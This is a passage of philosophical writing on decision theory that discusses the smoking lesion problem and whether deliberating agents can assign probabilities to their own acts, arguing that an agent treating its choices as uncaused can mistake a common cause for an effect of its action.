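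Huttegger mentions this dispute but sets it aside, because he finds it natural that deliberating agents can assign probabilities to their future acts. His model of deliberation requires it, as does Demski's theorem, where an agent that knows its strategy gives each act the probability specified by that strategy. Levi and Spohn's restriction is also hard to apply to an agent that randomises. Once the agent has decided to toss a coin and obey the result, it can predict its act as it would any other coin toss. On their view, it still can't predict whether it will decide to toss. Even without a probability for smoking, an agent could treat conditional probabilities as basic and still believe that it probably has the lesion if it smokes.

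The main objection to all these views is that they describe how a choice looks to the agent, not how the act comes about. Suppose an agent plans to smoke in 1% of rounds but has a 1% leak. As before, the lesion will be present in about two thirds of the rounds in which the agent smokes, even if it regards every choice as free at the time. If the agent already knows that the lesion comes first, this attitude does no harm, because the agent can ignore the correlation and collect the 10 units from smoking. But if it is trying to learn whether smoking causes the lesion, treating its acts as uncaused will lead it to mistake the lesion for an effect of smoking.

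Menzies and Price could answer that only the probabilities for truly free acts are relevant, so the rounds in which the lesion took over don't count. To use this answer, the agent would have to know which of its acts were free, but all of them may have seemed free while it was deliberating.
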